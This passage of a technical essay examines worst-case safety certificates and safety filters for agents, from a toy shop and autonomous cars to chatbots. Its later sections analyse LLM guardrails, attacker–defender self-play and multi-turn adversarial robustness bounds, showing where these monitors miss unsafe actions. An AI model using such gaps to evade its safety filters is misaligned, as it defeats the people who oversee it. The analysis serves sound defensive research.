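In the shop with momentum, the model treats third parties as acting only through *d*, a push on the rate at which the balance changes. A customer who persuades the agent to relax its own spending rules is acting on *u* instead, which the proof assumes only the agent controls. Widening the range of *d* does not fix this, because the customer's influence enters the equations through *u*.

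Errors in the bound and the dynamics are easier to quantify. At *v* = −10 the shop needs 12.5 units above its floor, assuming the agent can push with a strength of 6 and the opponent with a strength of 2. If the opponent can manage 3, the shop needs 100/(2 × 3), or about 16.7 units. The same is true if the opponent's limit is correct but the agent can manage only 5, perhaps because one supplier refuses to cancel a standing order. In either case, a shop with 13 units above its floor would pass the check but could still fall below the floor.

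The proof also assumes that the agent knows *x* and *v*. If a delayed sales report shows −10 when the true rate is −12, the agent will calculate that it needs 12.5 units when it actually needs 18. Such errors can be accidental, but an opponent who knows how the agent forms its estimates may be able to cause them.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the assumed bound on the disturbance doesn't have to be right in every state. For any level of guaranteed margin, say 5 units, it is enough that the true disturbance stays within the bound in the states where *V* is exactly 5, and that the agent uses its fallback policy there. A system that starts with *V* at 5 or more then stays at 5 or more, however wrong the bound may be elsewhere. To drop below 5, the system would have to pass through one of those states, where the fallback policy keeps *V* from falling further.

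This result is very useful for a drone, whose height changes continuously, but less useful for a bank account, because a single $5,000 withdrawal can make the balance jump from well above the chosen level to well below it. A designer of financial agents therefore needs a bound that also covers the states from which such a jump could start.

### When caution invites aggression

An agent whose certificate holds for all permitted behaviour can still change how others behave towards it. For example, drivers who discover that autonomous cars always give way may start to cut in front of them.

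Something like this may already be happening on American roads. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 recordings from Waymo's autonomous cars and found 706 cases of a human driver changing lanes into the space ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 of one doing so ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. Most of the difference remained when they compared only vehicles travelling at similar speeds.

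Drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to yield, or they may have judged, correctly, that its reliable braking makes a smaller gap safe. Alhuraish and colleagues leave both explanations open, and since the recordings don't follow individual drivers over time, they can't show anyone learning. But the very smallest gaps were less common in front of the Waymo car, where 9.1 per cent were under 5 metres, against 14.4 per cent in front of human drivers. A safety margin tuned to typical human traffic would therefore be too small for the autonomous car, but a bound that allowed for the closest cut-ins between human drivers might still hold.

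Simulators provide evidence that people's behaviour changes over time. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), people repeatedly met an autonomous car designed to influence them. By the last encounter, online participants chose to pass it more often than at first, and in-person drivers got further along the road. Some of this may be practice with the simulator, a possibility acknowledged in the paper.

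Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023) model this worry mathematically in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*. A human driver and an autonomous car meet on a narrow road with gravel on both sides, and each is either cautious or aggressive. If both are cautious, they slow down and pass each other on the paved surface. If only one is cautious, it has to crawl along the gravel while the other takes the centre at full speed. If both are aggressive, they pass each other at full speed.

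Each vehicle's reward is the distance it covers minus a charge for fuel. In the case that Zhang and colleagues call type A, two cautious vehicles earn 65.5 each. An aggressive vehicle earns 96.8 against a cautious one, which gets 17.9, and two aggressive vehicles lose 69.2 each. This is a game of chicken, in which each vehicle does best by doing the opposite of the other. The assumption that road users play this game has some experimental support. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), pedestrians faced a real vehicle in a controlled setting, and how often they yielded followed the S-shaped curve that a model of the game predicts.

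The drivers in the model learn from their average reward and have no information about the crash risk. Zhang and colleagues use three standard learning rules from evolutionary game theory and a mixture of them. Under all of these, the share of cautious drivers shrinks as long as aggression brings a higher reward. Against a car that is always cautious, an aggressive driver's reward is 31.3 higher per meeting than a cautious driver's, so eventually every driver becomes aggressive.

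The paper compares three policies for the car. Worst-case control is always cautious. The equilibrium policy is cautious just often enough, about 74 per cent of the time in type A, for drivers to do equally well whichever way they behave, and drivers are cautious at the same rate. The third policy, which the paper proposes, responds to how drivers behave. When fewer of them are cautious than the designer wants, the car becomes aggressive more often, until caution is the better choice for drivers and they return to it.

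Zhang and colleagues ran the narrow-road simulation with four sets of speeds, steering errors and fuel costs, and matched each to a familiar traffic situation. The table gives crashes per 10,000 meetings. The last two columns follow from the paper's payoffs and formulas.

| Type and typical situation | Both cautious | Worst-case control, after drivers learn | Equilibrium | Lowest risk under the proposed policy |
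|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: junction with stop signs | 7.8 | 10.9 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| B: narrow road with falling rocks | 14.7 | 13.4 | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| C: lane change | 5.8 | 7.3 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| D: lane change at high speed | 5.7 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.4 |

In type A, learning raises the crash risk 40 per cent above its level when everyone stays cautious, and the proposed policy removes most of the increase. It also earns the two vehicles more in total, about 127 against 115 for worst-case control. In type C, learning does similar harm, but the proposed policy's safety advantage over worst-case control is too small to show in the table. In types B and D, a meeting between an aggressive driver and a cautious car is safer than one between two cautious vehicles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an aggressive driver on the hazardous narrow road settles sooner who goes first, and that slowing down to yield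 in fast traffic can itself make a crash more likely. The case against worst-case control on safety grounds therefore rests mainly on one of the four types. All the drivers are also simulated, and each has only two ways to behave and can't switch during a meeting.

None of this contradicts the guarantee, because the cautious car's rule is to keep a safe distance from the other vehicle, and in the model it does so in every meeting. Zhang and colleagues explain in the extended version of their paper that the crashes they count happen when either vehicle is moving too fast on the gravel. The failure set did not include that event. A designer who added it would get a different certificate, which might require the car to wait before the narrow stretch. Strictly, no worst-case proof could cover the gravel in this simulation, because the random steering errors have no upper limit.

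The model also equates worst-case control with always giving way, which a safety filter doesn't require. The agent can act freely inside the safe set, so a certified car can hold its lane whenever it has room, and drivers would then gain less by pushing. But at the edge of the safe set the filter has to make the car yield, and people who know where the edge is can push the car towards it. The proposed policy avoids this only by giving up the guarantee. In type A, even after every driver has become cautious, the car ignores its safe distance in about a quarter of all meetings.

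The study does undermine the step from "this agent never breaks its safety rule" to "people are safer with this agent around". It also gives designers a reason to worry about their own assumptions. Suppose that each time the agent is driven to the edge of its safe set, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the bound or the dynamics turn out to be wrong and the system fails. If the agent is driven there 100 times a year, the annual risk is about 1 per cent. If people learn to push it there 1,000 times a year, the risk rises to 9.5 per cent, though the proof and the agent have not changed.

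## When a strong opponent leaves no safe state

A safe set gets smaller as the designer assumes a stronger opponent. Beyond some strength, either no safe state remains or the agent can do nothing useful in the ones that do. The system may still be safe in practice, because real third parties may never behave as badly as the assumed opponent, but the designer can't certify it without changing the system or the assumptions.

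### The shop near its limit

In the shop with momentum, the agent can change the rate *v* by up to *U* = 6 per day and the opponent can change it by up to *D*. A falling balance is safe if *x* ≥ *v*²/(2(*U* − *D*)). With *x* in units of $100, a shop losing $1,000 a day (*v* = −10) needs a balance of 16.7 at *D* = 3, 50 at *D* = 5 and 500 ($50,000) at *D* = 5.9. In the last case *U* − *D* is only 0.1 per day, so the balance can keep falling for 100 days.

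At *D* = 6, the opponent can cancel everything the agent does. A falling balance, however large, keeps falling until it reaches the floor, so no state with negative *v* is safe. A shop that is breaking even or gaining money can still hold *v* where it is. Above 6, the opponent has strength left over after cancelling the agent's push and can drive *v* below zero from any starting value, so no state is safe forever.

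A guarantee for a limited time is still possible. If both sides push as hard as they can, the balance after *t* days is *x* + *vt* − (*D* − 6)*t*²/2. When *D* is 6 or more, this expression is smallest at the start or the end of the period, so the agent can survive *T* days exactly when *x* ≥ 0 and

*x* ≥ (*D* − 6)*T*²/2 − *vT*

The same condition applies to a weaker opponent if *T* is too short for the balance to turn. The table gives the reserve needed at *v* = −10, in units of $100.

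| Opponent's limit *D* | To be safe forever | For 30 days | For 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 5.9 | 500 | 255 | 29.6 |
| 6 | No reserve is enough | 300 | 30 |
| 7 | No reserve is enough | 750 | 34.5 |

The threshold at *D* = 6 matters only for a promise with no end date, not for one that covers three days. A promise with no end date is fragile even just below the threshold. If a designer estimates *D* at 5.9 and the true value is 2 per cent higher, the designer has no certificate.

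### A price gap that grows by itself

The shop's rate of loss stays the same if nobody intervenes, but some quantities grow on their own. Let *x* now be the gap, in cents, between an item's market price and the price an agent is supposed to maintain. Suppose that buyers who follow trends widen any gap by a fifth each round. The next gap is

*x*′ = 1.2*x* + *u* + *w*

The agent can push the price by up to 6 cents in either direction (*u*), and the opponent can push it by up to *W* cents (*w*). A gap of more than 100 cents counts as failure.

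Suppose the agent must move first. The rules are the same for positive and negative gaps, so the largest safe set extends equally far, to some distance *b*, on both sides of zero. At *x* = *b* the agent's best push is −6, and the opponent can answer with +*W*. The result must still be in the safe set, so 1.2*b* − 6 + *W* ≤ *b*, which gives

*b* ≤ (6 − *W*)/0.2

There is also a lower limit on *b*. Wherever the agent puts the price, the opponent can move it up or down by *W* cents. Those two outcomes are 2*W* apart and both must be safe, so *b* must be at least *W*. The two limits are compatible only if *W* ≤ (6 − *W*)/0.2, which means *W* ≤ 5. When *W* ≤ 5, the interval with *b* = (6 − *W*)/0.2 is safe, because the agent can always bring 1.2*x* + *u* within *b* − *W* of zero.

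At *W* = 4, every gap of up to 10 cents is safe, and at *W* = 5, every gap of up to 5 cents is safe. At *W* = 5.1, no gap is safe, not even zero, because *b* would have to be both at least 5.1 and at most 4.5.

If the agent sees *w* before it acts, it doesn't have to leave room for a later push in either direction, so only the first condition remains. The interval then shrinks smoothly as *W* grows, until at *W* = 6 only a gap of zero is safe and the agent must cancel every push exactly.

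| Opponent's limit *W* | Largest safe gap if the agent moves first | Pushes open to the agent at *x* = 0 when it moves first | Largest safe gap if the agent sees *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | −6 to 6 | 10 |
| 4.5 | 7.5 | −3 to 3 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 only | 5 |
| 5.5 | None | None | 2.5 |
| 6 | None | None | 0 |

As the opponent gets stronger, the agent loses its choice of action before the safe set disappears. At *W* = 5 the set is still 10 cents wide, but only one push is safe at each point in it, so a safety filter would override nearly everything the agent proposed.

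The collapse is also easy to miss in a computation. At *W* = 5.5, with the agent moving first, pruning starts from gaps of up to 100 cents and removes the unsafe ones round by round. After 20 rounds every gap of up to 5 cents still looks safe, but round 21 removes them all. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) uses a set computed until it stops changing, on the grounds that the unsafe region typically stops growing after some time. A designer who relies on this has to check that the region has stopped growing.

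### When no certificate can exist

*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) derives collapse conditions for linear systems with any number of variables. The agent moves first, knowing the current state but not the opponent's current push. The conditions can be checked one direction at a time, without computing the safe set. In a suitable direction, called an eigenvector, a combination of the state variables behaves like the price gap and is multiplied by a fixed number λ at each step.

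Suppose λ is positive and the limits are the same on both sides of zero. Let *L* be the largest permitted value of the combination, and let *U* and *W* be the most that the agent and the opponent can add to it in one step. No state can stay within the limits for *k* steps if

*W*(1 + λ + … + λᵏ⁻¹) > *L* + *U*(1 + λ + … + λᵏ⁻²)

The left side adds up the opponent's pushes, including their growth since they were made. The right side is the available room plus the agent's pushes, which have one fewer term because the agent can answer each push only at the next step.

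For guarantees that last forever, the condition depends on λ, assuming that λ*L* is larger than *U*. If λ is 1 or more, no safe set exists when *W* > *U*/λ. If λ is less than 1, so that deviations shrink by themselves, no safe set exists when *W* > *U* + (1 − λ)*L*.

The price example has λ = 1.2 and *U* = 6, so the threshold is 6/1.2 = 5, as in the direct calculation. A push of 5 cents grows to 6 cents, the most the agent can undo, before the agent can respond. The finite version also agrees. With *L* = 100, an opponent needs just over 5.5 cents per round to force a failure within 20 rounds from any starting gap, and about 8.7 cents to force one within 10. In the shop with daily moves, *v* carries over from one day to the next, so λ = 1 and the threshold is 6 again.

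*L* does not appear in the condition for λ ≥ 1, so a looser safety limit only delays the failure. At *W* = 5.5, allowing a gap of $10 instead of $1 gives the agent 12 more rounds. If gaps shrank by a fifth each round instead of growing, the limit would greatly affect how much the opponent needs to force a failure. With λ = 0.8 and *L* = 100, it would need more than 26 cents per round.

Trodden and colleagues also discuss an opponent who sees the agent's push and applies its exact opposite. Any existing gap then grows as if the agent were absent. They compare this to an attack that blocks the agent's commands, as a payment processor could do by rejecting every order. In the price example, the opponent needs a strength of 6 to cancel the agent's push completely, but with slightly more than 5 it can still force a failure by always pushing the gap further from zero. Knowing that an attack is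 under way does not help the agent, because even its best response is too weak.

The opponent can leave no safe state by attacking in a direction other than the least stable one. One example in the paper has two variables and two directions of growth. Deviations grow by 50 per cent per step in one direction, changing sign each time, and by 20 per cent in the other. The agent's input can range from −0.5 to 1. The formulas give a threshold of about 0.53 for the faster direction and 0.29 for the slower one. The slower direction has the lower threshold because the agent's input has little effect there. An opponent who can shift each variable by 0.3 therefore leaves no safe state, although the agent's strongest input is more than three times as large.

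Exceeding any of these thresholds rules out a certificate, but staying below all of them doesn't prove that one exists. In another example with the same structure as the shop with daily moves, the safe set disappears against a slightly weaker opponent than the formulas predict. A designer can still use the formulas as a quick check before starting a long computation.

In some nonlinear systems, an agent can stay safe against a stronger opponent. In *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control*, Das and Yorke (2018) study a toy economy whose growth rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises for a while and then drops sharply if it gets too high. They count any value below 0.5 as a crash. A disturbance can shift the rate by up to 0.05 per step, while the controller, which sees the disturbance before acting, can shift it by only 0.04.

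In the price example, an agent at such a disadvantage would have no safe set, but the toy economy has one made of three separate intervals, near 0.59, 0.75 and 0.81. The controller only has to reach one of these intervals, not undo the disturbance, because from each of them the economy's own movement brings the rate back within reach of the set. When the controller's limit falls to about 0.036, one interval shrinks to a point, and below that limit the whole set vanishes. The method needs an exact formula for how the economy moves, and a designer is unlikely to have one for customers.

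### Many small opponents

Many weak parties can together form a strong opponent. Suppose each customer can move the price by at most 0.01 cents per round, so 500 customers acting together can move it by 5 cents. If the agent moves first, it has a safe set against 500 customers but not against 501. If it sees the customers' moves before it acts, it still has a safe set against 600.

If customers push up or down independently at random, the standard deviation of their total push is 0.01 × √*n* cents for *n* customers, or about 0.22 cents for 501. For 10,000 customers it is 1 cent, compared with 100 cents if they all push the same way. A model with independent noise would therefore show a large margin in a system that has no worst-case certificate.

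A growing business can lose its certificate in this way even if no customer becomes more hostile. Each new customer adds 0.01 to *W*, so the agent's limit *U* has to grow by 0.012 to keep *W* below *U*/1.2. In the first version of the shop, the certificate holds for any number of customers because each sale brings in the money that a refund could later take out.

*Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2021) uses a similar sum for groups of robots. It adds up the worst contribution that each hostile robot can make to the barrier condition and requires the normal robots' combined efforts to outweigh the total, so several normal robots can offset an opponent that none of them could offset alone. The method assumes that the normal robots know which robots are hostile. A shop usually doesn't know which of its customers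 are hostile, so it has to count every customer as hostile.

When third parties act through several channels, the directions of their pushes matter as well as the sizes. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) builds on a theorem by Hájek for linear systems in which the controller can observe the hostile inputs as they happen. The designer works out which pushes the controller would still have after cancelling any possible combination of hostile inputs. The controller can bring the system to rest at a given time against every opponent exactly when it could do so with only these leftover pushes and no opponent. In the shop with *D* = 2, the leftover push is up to 6 − 2 = 4, which is the difference in the reserve formula. Three hostile channels of sizes 1, 2 and 2.5 would leave only 0.5.

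An agent can't counteract an opponent that changes something the agent has no control over. For example, an agent with unlimited control over its spending still can't offset a program that deletes its customer records. If losing those records counts as failure, extra money does not restore the safe set.

### Safe sets in which the agent can only wait

A safe set can contain many states from which the agent cannot reach its target. At *D* = 6, a shop that is exactly breaking even can stay above its floor forever, but only by responding to every hostile push at full strength. If it has 5 units and needs 20 to pay a supplier, the opponent can hold *v* at zero and the shop will never reach 20. In the reach-avoid game, the agent therefore cannot win from any breaking-even state with less than 20 units.

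In other systems the agent can stay safe only by doing nothing, like the shop that buys no stock. Halting can still be a useful fallback if it is safe, which the designer can check by fixing the agent's action at zero and recomputing the safe set. Trodden and colleagues give an exact formula for this case in linear systems. If price gaps shrink by a fifth each round and the limit is 100 cents, halting is safe against pushes of up to 20 cents, because a gap at the limit shrinks by 20 cents before the next push. If gaps grow by a fifth each round, halting is unsafe against any push, however small.

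Whether the shop has a safe state depends on what halting does. In the first version, an agent that stops spending keeps its margin. In the version with momentum, switching off the software sets *u* to zero but leaves the standing orders in place. If *v* is −10, the shop goes on losing $1,000 a day. If the shop is only breaking even, an opponent of any strength can still start a decline that nobody will correct. A safe stop would have to cancel the standing orders and close the channels that third parties use.

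Bouvier and Ornik describe a similar problem on the International Space Station. A software failure fired the thrusters of the newly docked Nauka module, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters pushed back until Nauka ran out of fuel. Switching off the other thrusters would only have left Nauka's thrust unopposed.

### What can restore a usable set

Suppose *D* is 5, so that a shop losing $1,000 a day needs 50 units in reserve. Raising the agent's limit from 6 to 7 halves this to 25. Closing third-party channels worth one unit has the same effect, because only the difference between the two limits matters. If the agent instead takes over such a channel, for instance by controlling refunds that customers used to trigger, its own limit rises to 7 and the opponent's falls to 4, so the shop needs only 16.7 units.

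Losing a channel to an outsider has the opposite effect. If the outsider gains control of one unit of the agent's strength, the limits become 5 for the agent and 6 for the opponent, and no state is safe forever. Giving an AI agent more power therefore strengthens the certificate only if outsiders can't take control of that power. Closing a channel doesn't carry this risk, but customers lose whatever the channel allowed them to do.

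More power also doesn't help if it takes effect too late. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (Liu and Ozay, 2021) gives an example with ten variables in a chain. The agent can push the last variable as hard as it likes, but each push takes ten steps to reach the first one, and disturbances are added along the way. If every variable must stay between −1 and 1, no safe set exists once the disturbances can exceed 2/9.

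Acting more often helps an agent that moves first, as it did when the agent managing stock acted every hour. If both sides in the price example acted ten times as often, with a tenth of the strength each time, the threshold would rise from 5 to about 5.9.

Advance notice of the opponent's pushes can raise the threshold further. Liu and Ozay solve a general version of the price example, and their formula gives a threshold of 5 when the agent moves first, 6 when it sees the current push, and 7.2 when it also sees the next one. Notice helps because an early correction, like a gap, grows by a fifth before the next push. When *W* is between 6 and 7.2, however, whether a gap is safe depends on the next two pushes. With *W* = 7, a gap of zero is safe if both pushes are zero but unsafe if both are 7.

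In the chain of ten variables, notice of more than six steps does not raise the threshold. *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control* (Liu and Ozay, 2023) proves that, for a broad class of linear systems, the remaining benefit of longer notice shrinks exponentially as the notice gets longer. A shop could get some notice by requiring customers to announce large returns a few days ahead. Unlike a forecast, this rule would also bind hostile customers.

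If none of these changes is possible, a shorter horizon may restore a certificate. At *D* = 7, 34.5 units keep the shop from falling below its floor for three days, but the worst case leaves it at the floor and losing $1,300 a day. No further guarantee is possible from there, so consecutive three-day certificates cannot be combined into a longer one. The short certificate is useful if the situation changes at the deadline, for example because a sale ends or a person who can close the account takes over. On the space station, the fuel supply set the deadline.

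A designer can also recover a safe set in the model by assuming a weaker opponent. Lowering *D* from 6 to 5 reduces the required reserve from an impossible amount to $5,000, but it doesn't change what any third party can do. The lower value is legitimate if a payment limit or a contract actually prevents the stronger action. If the designer chose it because it produced a certificate, the shop is no safer than before.

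## Users as opponents in a conversation

A payment limit caps what a customer can withdraw, but no similar rule limits what a user can write to an AI agent. A user can lie, change the subject, or come back the next day and try again. The state of a conversation is also harder to define than the shop's state, which was a balance and a rate of change. It includes what each side believes and what the user will do after closing the window.

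In 2024 Bajcsy and Fisac proposed treating a conversation between a user and a chatbot as a game that the Isaacs equation can describe. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot's advice to take a bowl is harmless when given, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. A check for harmful words would not flag this advice. A filter that looks ahead would change the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

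### A game over the AI's internal state

The game has three kinds of state: the outside world, the user's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal state *z*. For a chatbot, *z* can be the list of numbers a language model uses to encode the conversation so far. The AI has direct access only to *z*, so Bajcsy and Fisac define safety in terms of *z*. In each round, the AI takes an action *u* and the user takes an action *d*, such as sending a message, rating one of the AI's answers or making a purchase. The AI may also receive an observation *o*, such as a sensor reading or a web page. Its internal state then becomes *f*(*z*, *u*, *d*, *o*).

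A failure is the violation of a critical human need. The true failure set consists of states of the world and the user, which the AI may be unable to observe. The proposal therefore uses an inferred failure set, which contains every *z* in which the AI judges that a failure may have happened. Designers can specify some of this set with rules and some with a language model's common sense, but the rest has to come from individual users. For example, a user might tell the AI about an allergy, but the AI might have to infer from a user's reactions that a topic distresses them.

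The action bound depends on *z*, so what the designer expects of a user can change during the conversation. Assuming that users never knowingly harm themselves would be risky here, because Bajcsy and Fisac motivate their work partly with the case of a chatbot that fuelled a person's thoughts of self-harm.

With a margin function *g*(*z*) that is negative in the inferred failure set, the value function is

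*V*(*z*) = max over AI policies of [ min over user policies of (the smallest *g* that occurs from *z* onward) ]

where the user policies must respect the action bound.

Bajcsy and Fisac then state a theorem about safety filters. If the monitor finds that the fallback policy can keep the system safe from the first state, *z* never enters the inferred failure set, whichever model proposes the replies and whatever the user does within the bound. The guarantee holds even for a poor fallback policy, as long as the monitor correctly predicts when that policy will succeed, but the filter then has to intervene more often.

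### When the AI is wrong about the user

The theorem's guarantee applies to the AI's representation of the world, which can be wrong. Suppose an assistant pays a user's bills and must keep at least $1,000 in her account. She tells it that her salary will arrive on Friday, and it schedules a large payment for Saturday. The salary doesn't arrive and the balance drops to $400. Until the assistant checks the account, its internal state still represents a balance of at least $1,000, so *z* has not entered the inferred failure set and the theorem still holds. A user who wants to cause a failure can mislead the assistant in the same way on purpose, because her messages help determine *z*.

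Staying out of the inferred failure set guarantees staying out of the true one if two conditions hold. First, each *z* must stand for a set of possible situations that always includes the real one. Second, the inferred failure set must include every *z* for which at least one of those situations is a failure. Bajcsy and Fisac describe *z* as implicitly encoding a set of possibilities, but nobody has proved that the set encoded by a language model's internal state always includes the real situation.

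The second condition can also make the theorem useless. An assistant that meets a new user can't rule out that the person is already in financial trouble, so the conversation would start inside the inferred failure set and the filter could guarantee nothing. The bill-paying assistant can easily avoid this by reading the balance from the bank instead of asking. Psychological harm can't be measured as directly. Bajcsy and Fisac note that a chatbot that makes a racist remark may not readily detect its effect on the reader.

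### An average inside a worst-case equation

There is another gap in the equation that Bajcsy and Fisac give for computing *V*:

*V*(*z*) = max over *u* of [ min over *d* of min { *g*(*z*), average over *o* of *V*(*f*(*z*, *u*, *d*, *o*)) } ]

The equation assumes the user picks the worst action, but then averages over what the AI might observe next. The definition of the safe set is stricter because it requires that no future state be a failure.

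Suppose the assistant makes a payment and the next bank statement will show one of two results. With probability 0.9 the guaranteed margin is $100, and with probability 0.1 it is −$500. The average margin is 90 − 50 = $40, so the payment can count as safe under the equation even though it leads to failure one time in ten.

The result also depends on how the designer measures success. If the margin function counted any surplus above $20 as $20, the average would be $18 − $50 = −$32, and the same payment would be unsafe. In a pure worst-case game, this cap would not change the safe set, because only the sign of the margin matters.

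One repair is to replace the average with the minimum over all observations the model allows, which treats chance as part of the opponent and shrinks the safe set. Another is to set the margin to zero everywhere outside the failure set, where it stays negative. Any failure with nonzero probability then makes the average negative and the state unsafe. However, the function then gives no warning as the system approaches a failure, and a learning algorithm needs that warning.

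Bajcsy and Fisac expect that learned models will limit designers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and they warn that such assurances do not rule out rare disasters. Their theorem is therefore better read as a description of what a filter would have to achieve than as a certificate for any existing chatbot.

### Guardrails trained without an opponent

Bajcsy and Fisac later helped build working filters of this kind. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail called ReGuard, a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) trained by reinforcement learning in simulators. ReGuard estimates whether another model's proposed action will lead to failure later and, if so, substitutes a safer one.

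The value function in this work is

*V*(*z*) = max over AI policies of (the smallest margin that occurs from *z* onward)

There is no longer a minimum over user policies. Any user is part of the environment and responds to the AI by a rule that the simulator fixes in advance. According to a footnote, allowing for several possible real states would bring back a max-min problem, but the experiments don't use that version.

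In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. This required planning, because an agent that removed cheap items first would run out of removals. ReGuard succeeded on 87.5 per cent of the starting carts. GPT-4o, a much larger model with no special training for the task, did equally well, and the small model ReGuard is based on reached 62.5 per cent.

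The test used only eight starting carts, so these figures correspond to seven, seven and five successes. Seven out of eight is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 47 and 99.7 per cent. The test also has no third party, so no seller changes a price and the user never asks for one more item.

The driver-advice test does include a simulated person, a driver among obstacles played by a second language model. ReGuard can influence the car only by writing advice. Pandya and colleagues gave the driver one of two fixed personas. The default persona has no special instructions, and the other follows advice only if convinced it is urgent. They also put the correct steering action into ReGuard's prompt, so the test measures only how well it persuades the driver. The table shows the results when ReGuard intervened only if it judged the driver's intended action unsafe.

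| Simulated driver | Reached the goal safely, alone | With ReGuard | Failed, alone | With ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

ReGuard adapted its wording to the persona. For the driver who wanted urgency, it stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. A real driver might respond to capitals at first but ignore them by the twentieth warning, especially after a few false alarms. The simulated drivers don't learn from experience, so the test can't show whether the advice would keep working. Neither of them is trying to crash. The original definition of safety requires success against every user policy within the bound, and good results with two policies are weak evidence of success against the others.

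In a separate test, in which the model steered the car itself, ReGuard's monitor identified as unsafe only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover. It missed the rest, which is an error that a certificate must not make. Pandya and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee and that their method needs a simulator that reliably reports safety outcomes.

A designer could restore the opponent by training another model to play the most harmful user within the bound, as ISAACS does with disturbances to robots. Some researchers already train language models against simulated attackers. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacker and the defender play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A theorem in the paper shows that if they reach an equilibrium, the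 defender is safe against every attacker policy that the rules allow. It doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and the rules allow only attackers that use a set format and can still write harmless prompts.

*MAGIC* (2026) criticises an earlier theorem of this type for guaranteeing only that the average score for each prompt is non-negative, which lets good replies offset an unsafe one. The average in the value equation has the same problem. *MAGIC*'s own theorem covers every reply the defender might produce at equilibrium.

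Another objection, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), is that the game isn't zero-sum because attackers' and defenders' interests aren't exactly opposed. This may well matter for training, where a defender could learn more from a realistic attacker. It doesn't weaken a worst-case proof, because the proof covers every permitted user, whatever their goals.

### Certifying a conversation turn by turn

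*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that open-source models responded safely at the first turn 85 to 100 per cent of the time, but that first-turn safety did not reliably predict their behaviour in long conversations. It also cites real cases of harm that reportedly developed over weeks or months.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to bound the risk over a whole conversation. They define *k*-turn robustness as the probability that all *k* turns stay safe against the most harmful user the bound allows. This user can adapt, choosing each message after seeing how the conversation has gone.

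However, the action bound is very tight. At each turn, the user may send only a slightly edited version of a reference message, with at most five character edits in the main experiments. "Please refund order 1182" could become "Pleese refund order 1183", but not "Your manager has already approved my refund".

Let *p* be the lowest probability that one turn stays safe, over all safe states and all permitted messages. If all earlier turns were safe, the next one is safe with probability at least *p*, so a conversation of *k* turns is safe throughout with probability at least *pᵏ*. For *p* = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. A designer who needs a probability of at least 0.9 can use this bound to certify only two turns.

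Liu and colleagues prove that *pᵏ* is exactly right for some systems, such as one in which every turn is a fresh draw that the user can't influence. A better bound therefore needs assumptions about how conversations develop, and they propose two.

In the paper's model, conversations fall into regions called modes, and staying within a mode is safer than switching to another. In its example, a turn within a mode is safe with probability 0.98 and a switch with probability 0.7. For a 20-turn conversation with three switches, the bound on the probability that the whole conversation is safe is then 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.24. The simple bound, which uses *p* = 0.9 for every turn, gives 0.12.

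But the user can influence how often the conversation switches. If it switched at every turn, the same formula would give less than 0.001. The improvement in the example assumes a fixed number of switches, but the paper's algorithm searches for the worst sequence of modes, so its computed bounds don't. Liu and colleagues found the modes by clustering 500 safe conversations, and they acknowledge that these may not cover the states an attacker would reach.

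The second assumption is safety persistence. From every safe state and against every permitted user, the next state must, with probability at least β, both be safe and keep a set fraction of the current safety margin. (This β is not the rationality parameter.) The conversation is then safe with probability at least βᵏ, which Liu and colleagues present as an improvement over *pᵏ* when β is larger than *p*.

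By definition, β can't be larger than *p*. Being safe and keeping enough margin is never more likely than just being safe, and *p* is the lowest probability of being safe over the same states and messages. So βᵏ can equal *pᵏ* but can't exceed it.

A third bound combines the two assumptions and has a similar problem. It equals the bound from modes multiplied by an additional β for every switch. Since β is at most 1, the combined bound can't be higher than the bound from modes alone. Yet for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat at five turns, the paper reports 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for modes alone. It also reports β as 0.79 and *p* as 0.78. These figures can't all be correct values of the quantities the paper defines.

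### What sampled messages can prove

The way Liu and colleagues estimate β may explain part of the discrepancy. For each mode, they sample 100 pairs of a state and a permitted message, generate a reply to each, and count how often the next state is safe and keeps enough margin. They then lower the result to allow for sampling error. This procedure estimates an average over messages, while the definition requires the worst message, and the allowance for sampling error doesn't correct for that difference.

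Suppose that one permitted message in 1,000 always causes a failure. The average success rate is 99.9 per cent, and a sample of 100 messages has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the bad one. An opponent who finds that message will send it every time, so the true β is zero. Testing every permitted message is impractical, because there are about 20 trillion ways to replace exactly five letters in a message of 50 letters.

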